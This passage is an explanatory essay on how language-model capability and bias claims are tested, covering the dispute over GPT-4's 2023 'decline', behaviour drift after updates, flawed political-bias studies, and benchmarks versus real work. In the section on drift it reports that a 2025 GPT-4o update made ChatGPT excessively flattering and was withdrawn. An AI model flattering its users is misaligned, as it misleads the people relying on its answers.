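|---|---|---|
| March | 27.0% | 83.6% |
| June | 32.0% | 35.2% |

The correct answer varied from one range to the next, so a fixed guess cannot explain the March version's 83.6%. The June version usually answered that there was exactly one happy number. When the prompt didn't ask for step-by-step reasoning, the June version did slightly better than the March version, but almost all of the benefit of asking for it had disappeared.

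The same thing happened with the primes, where GPT-4's average response shrank from 821 characters to about four. Narayanan and Kapoor reproduced this and mentioned it in their notes, but thought it did not affect their main point because GPT-4 had not really carried out the check in March either. That answer is less convincing for the happy numbers, where writing out the steps had evidently helped.

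A refusal to write out steps is still a change in behaviour. Showing that the June version still had the capability would require a prompt that restored its performance, perhaps by giving it a worked example or asking for each step separately. Neither team reported such a prompt. On the balanced prime test, Chen and colleagues found that the June version scored 51.1% when asked for steps and 51.0% when not. The programming result is the only one of these declines where anyone showed that the model still had the ability.

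Chen and colleagues attribute many of the changes to GPT-4's weaker instruction following. They asked it not to say "sorry" or describe itself as an AI model when responding to sensitive questions, and it complied 74% of the time in March and 19% in June. Its accuracy on single, simple formatting instructions changed by only −2 to +4 percentage points, but combining two instructions could cause a larger drop. Accuracy fell by 24 points when GPT-4 had to remove quotation marks and also add a comma to each word.

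The study's most dramatic figure deserves less weight. The share of responses that gave a yes-or-no answer in square brackets as instructed fell from 99.5% to 0.5%. The June version did use the brackets, but it failed because it capitalised the first letter.

GPT-4 improved on one test, in which the researchers connected it to LangChain, a popular software toolkit, to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. Its rate of exactly correct answers rose from 1.2% in March to 37.8% in June. The example in the paper suggests that the March score was low because GPT-4 found the right answer but did not put it in the format that the software required. GPT-4 had become worse at following several kinds of instruction, though not all of them.

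Chen and colleagues also changed how they presented their main result when they revised the paper. In the first abstract, they called the March version "very good" at identifying primes and cited the fall from 97.6% to 2.4%. In the paper that the *Harvard Data Science Review* published in 2024, they called it "reasonable" at telling primes from composites and cited the fall from 84% to 51%.

### Why drift matters either way

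Both sides agreed that behaviour drift, a change in a model's responses to the same prompts after an update, can do as much damage as a loss of capability. People spend time finding prompts that work, and an update can make those prompts useless. Zou warned in VentureBeat that a sudden change in a model could "break your entire stack", meaning all the software a company has built around it. Average accuracy can hide this drift. On questions from the American medical licensing exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed.

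Snapshots offer some protection. According to OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023), software that requested "gpt-4" would switch to the June version automatically on 27 June, while developers who needed more time could request the March snapshot by name. OpenAI promised not to change a snapshot in ways that would affect its output. It had planned to withdraw the March snapshots on 13 September, but on 20 July, during the argument over the paper, it extended the date to at least June 2024. In the same update, OpenAI acknowledged that a new version might do worse on some tasks even if most of its measurements had improved.

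A snapshot only postpones the problem, since developers must eventually move to a newer version and researchers cannot repeat their experiments once the old one is gone. Willison (2023), in *Study claims ChatGPT is losing capability, but some experts aren’t convinced*, doubted that GPT-4 had become weaker and thought people were noticing more of its flaws as the novelty wore off. But he suggested that the lack of release notes might be "the biggest story here", because developers could not build dependable software on a model that changed in undocumented ways.

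Drift has also affected later models. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, and withdrew it within days because it had made ChatGPT excessively flattering. Chen and colleagues advised companies that rely on a language model to keep testing it on their own tasks, as the researchers had done with GPT-4.

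## What did the October 2023 talk conclude about capability claims?

In their October talk, Narayanan and Kapoor turned the disputes over exams and prime numbers into a general argument about testing language models. They named prompt sensitivity, construct validity and contamination as three hard problems. If a change in wording changes the result, a tester who has tried only one prompt cannot tell whether the result reflects the model or the prompt. Their example was GPT-4's supposed decline. They said GPT-4 had kept its capabilities and only needed slightly different prompts to show them, although nobody had demonstrated this except for programming.

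They said that exams written for people "tell us almost nothing" about a language model. They thought the Codeforces results were good evidence of contamination, but for the legal and medical exams, they said "we can't be sure".

In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor limited the argument to questions about AI's effects on society. Developers who build models or choose between them face somewhat different problems. Narayanan and Kapoor thought these problems were better understood and that evaluation frameworks such as Stanford's HELM already addressed them. A developer may only need to know which of two models does better on a given task, but someone studying how chatbots affect voters also has to know what voters ask them.

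### The study that found a liberal bias

The talk's example of a social question was whether ChatGPT has a liberal bias. Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rodrigues (2023) reported in *More human than human* that it did. They used the Political Compass, an online questionnaire of 62 statements such as "The freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents choose one of four answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The researchers asked the model to respond to each statement as itself, as an average Democrat and as an average Republican. They ran the questionnaire 100 times, shuffling the statements each time, and averaged the answers.

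The model's own answers had a correlation of 0.96 with those it gave for a Democrat and −0.12 with those it gave for a Republican. A correlation of 1 would mean the two sets of answers rose and fell exactly together, and 0 would mean they had no such relationship. The researchers found similar leanings towards Labour in Britain and Lula in Brazil.

Narayanan and Kapoor put the same 62 statements to ChatGPT and published the results in AI Snake Oil's *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?* The last row of this table shows the original study for comparison:

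| Model | Type of prompt | Direct answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Asks for its opinion | 8% |
| GPT-3.5 | Asks for its opinion | 39% |
| GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 | Multiple choice | about 80% each |
| text-davinci-003 | The study's own prompt | 100% |

When simply asked for its opinion, GPT-4 refused to give one on 52 of the 62 statements. The study's prompt told the model to leave out any explanation and list its choices separated by vertical bars. Narayanan and Kapoor guessed that this always produced an answer because OpenAI had trained its models to follow strict formats, which other software often depends on.

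But the study had also used a different model. The team tested text-davinci-003, an older, related model that ChatGPT did not run on, although the University of East Anglia announced that the research had used "version 3.5 of ChatGPT". The rise from 80% to 100% could therefore have come from the prompt, the model or both.

The most damaging objection came from Colin Fraser, whom AI Snake Oil credits in an update. He found that if the prompt asked about the Republican before the Democrat, the model's own answers mostly agreed with the Republican's. The researchers ran 100 rounds and shuffled the statements, but they always asked about the Democrat first, so repetition could reduce random error but not reveal or correct an error built into the prompt.

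One of the researchers, Victor Rangel, had already told the news site Cointelegraph that the paper was not the "last word on ChatGPT's political bias", according to VOI's *Academics Dispute Opinions Regarding Research Papers That Claim ChatGPT Has Left Political Bias*. The closest thing to a reply is the same team's follow-up study, *Assessing political bias and value misalignment in generative artificial intelligence* (Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rangel, 2025). This time they tested GPT-4 and compared its answers with those of real Americans in a Pew Research Center survey. When GPT-4 answered as an "average American", its answers followed those of left-wing Americans more closely than the real average did (a regression slope of 0.75 compared with 0.45, from only 19 questions).

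They also had GPT-4 write paragraphs on the survey's themes, to address the complaint that people don't ask chatbots multiple-choice questions. The paragraphs leaned left on most themes but right on some, such as American military supremacy. The follow-up addresses the earlier use of an outdated model and no longer relies only on the model's account of what each side believes. However, asking GPT-4 to answer as an average American tests how it represents the public's views, which may differ from the opinions it would give a user.

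### How much depends on the format

Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, tested ten models on the same questionnaire. Unless the prompt required a choice, three of the four GPT versions never picked one of the options and the fourth did so once. The researchers noted that this was in line with Narayanan and Kapoor's results. When they forced GPT-3.5 to choose and tried ten near-identical wordings, its answers contradicted each other on 23 of the 62 statements. For example, its response to the statement that sex outside marriage is usually immoral changed from agreement to disagreement when the prompt asked for its "view" instead of its "thoughts".

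GPT-3.5's answers also depended on format. On 19 statements, it mostly agreed in multiple choice but mostly disagreed when asked for a longer piece such as a blog post. Yet under all ten multiple-choice wordings, it stayed in the same quarter of the political map, economically left and socially libertarian. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the questionnaire partly because earlier studies found that models lean the same way on a range of tests, and partly because multiple choice makes it practical to collect millions of responses. This is a reasonable defence of using the questionnaire to measure a model's general leaning, but not its exact position or its answer to any one question.

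### Does bias exist apart from the users?

Narayanan and Kapoor's more radical hypothesis was that a chatbot's political bias "is not a construct that exists independently of a population of users". They were most concerned about bias in ordinary conversations, which depends on what people ask as well as on the model. Suppose a chatbot slants half its answers about gun control and none of its answers about tax. If 90% of a group's questions were about gun control and the rest were about tax, 45% of the answers would be slanted. If only 10% were about gun control, 5% would be.

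The October 2023 talk concluded that researchers needed to observe how people actually use AI. It proposed two ways to make this possible: AI companies should publish transparency reports about the use of their products, and researchers could build collections of real conversations.

*IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) took the second approach. The team extracted 212 political issues and 3,916 templates for writing requests, such as "write a blog about", from real users' messages. They worded each issue in a neutral, a positive and a negative way and combined each version with every template, which produced 2.49 million prompts. They then tested eight models on a sample of 1,000 templates. When the issue was worded neutrally, each model took a single stance in at least half its responses on more than 70% of the issues, though that stance was often neutral. For 20 issues, the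 team also had the opinions of voters who had volunteered on an American website. The models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 17 of those issues.

A lean that persists across 1,000 realistic requests is a property of the models, regardless of who uses them, and to that extent the hypothesis goes too far. It is more convincing about effects on society, because IssueBench weights every issue equally and so cannot measure how much slanted text people read.

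OpenAI has the data to estimate that. In *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), it applied its own test to a sample of real conversations and estimated that less than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses showed any sign of political bias. That figure covers all responses, and OpenAI says it is low partly because politically slanted questions are rare. If only one response in 1,000 were about politics, an overall rate of 0.01% could mean that up to 10% of political responses showed bias. Outsiders cannot check the sample, and OpenAI used one of its own models as the grader.

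The argument about realistic prompts has continued. *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) describes a *Washington Post* test that required models to answer political questions in 30 words. OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers. OpenAI said it could not replicate the findings, and Anthropic objected that most people do not use its products this way. The word limit may well encourage one-sided answers, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because Google's Gemini presented both sides more than 90% of the time under the same limit.

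### Faulty science and closed models

Narayanan and Kapoor extended their criticism to scientists who use machine learning in their research. Reviews in over a dozen fields had found a large share of such studies were faulty. One common fault is leakage, in which information about the test answers gets into the training data, much as in contamination. In the talk, Narayanan and Kapoor also rejected the idea of using language models to evaluate grant proposals. Researchers had recently used machine learning to predict which psychology findings would hold up, and critics replied that such models pick up on a paper's style rather than its scientific content.

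Closed models make faulty research harder to detect, because outsiders cannot inspect them or repeat an experiment once the company withdraws the version used. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore argued for open models and against proposals to require a license to build AI. Openness would make a test easier to repeat without making the test itself any better. Mistral 7B, which anyone can download, gave contradictory answers on 14 of the 62 statements in Röttger and colleagues' experiment with wording.

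### What a sound claim would need

Suppose a company announces that its model can review contracts. To satisfy Narayanan and Kapoor, it would have to try several wordings of the instructions and report how much the results varied. It would need to test the model on contracts that could not have been in the training data, such as new or private ones. It would also have to explain why success on the test should carry over to a law firm, where documents may be longer and messier and one missed clause can be very expensive. Even then, the best evidence would come from comparing the work of practising lawyers given the tool with that of lawyers without it.

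Few claims about AI meet this standard. Röttger and colleagues recommend making more modest claims, limited to the setting the researchers tested. They were writing about values and opinions, but the advice applies equally well to capabilities. For example, the claim that GPT-4 passed a particular bar exam with particular prompts needs much less evidence than the claim that it can practise law.

The same three problems can also make a score too low. In June 2023, for example, formatting marks sharply lowered GPT-4's programming score. A model that remembers a well-known puzzle may give the old answer when someone has changed a detail, even if it could have solved the new version. A benchmark may also leave out something that a model does well. In *Benchmarks distract us from what matters* (2025), Reiter objects to dismissing the improved emotional sensitivity of GPT-4.5, a later OpenAI model,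 just because it is hard to measure. He works on AI for patients and has repeatedly seen them upset by what language models write.

A bad test also doesn't show that what it tested for is absent. The tech site TechSpot made this mistake when it corrected its story about the Motoki study, under the headline *Study reveals left-wing bias in ChatGPT's responses (Correction: it doesn't)*. Narayanan and Kapoor had said only that the study provided little evidence of bias, and that ChatGPT might still express liberal views. An OpenAI model was among those that later leaned towards Democrats on IssueBench.

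### Narayanan's later work

Narayanan has since applied these ideas to other kinds of test. In 2024 he, Kapoor and Peter Henderson reviewed the use of AI in law. According to Reiter's summary, they argued that the capabilities that would matter most to lawyers are the hardest to measure.

That same year, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, including Narayanan, turned to agents, programs in which a language model carries out a task over many steps, often using other software. In *AI Agents That Matter* (2024), they complained that researchers reported accuracy and ignored cost. On one programming benchmark, they found that running a model again when its code failed was about as accurate as several elaborate agents, and much cheaper. The paper goes further than the talk, which had left developers' choices between models to existing frameworks, by arguing that agent benchmarks were serving those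 developers badly too.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between better AI methods, useful products and the adoption of those products. They argue that benchmarks mostly track the methods, so rapid progress on benchmarks need not bring equally rapid change to people's work. Scott Alexander and colleagues replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that people were already adopting AI very quickly, even in fields like medicine where Narayanan and Kapoor had expected caution. Fast adoption suggests that professionals find the tools useful, but it does not show whether their work has improved.

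### Benchmarks and real work

Concern about construct validity has become much more common since 2023. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. They found recurring weaknesses in what researchers chose to measure, the tasks they set and how they scored the answers, which undermined the conclusions. They made eight recommendations for designing better benchmarks. The review shows how widespread the problem is, but it doesn't measure how far benchmark scores differ from performance at work.

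For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, although the two models score about the same on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks. Still, these are substantial scores on professional tasks, and two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center.

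Epoch AI was testing what models could do by themselves. The best recent example of a study of professionals working with AI comes from breast-cancer screening. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (January 2026), Gommers and colleagues reported on a Swedish randomized trial of about 106,000 women. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The AI in this trial analyzes X-ray images, so the result cannot be applied to language models, but the trial measured a tool's effect on professional work, which Narayanan and Kapoor thought exam scores left out.
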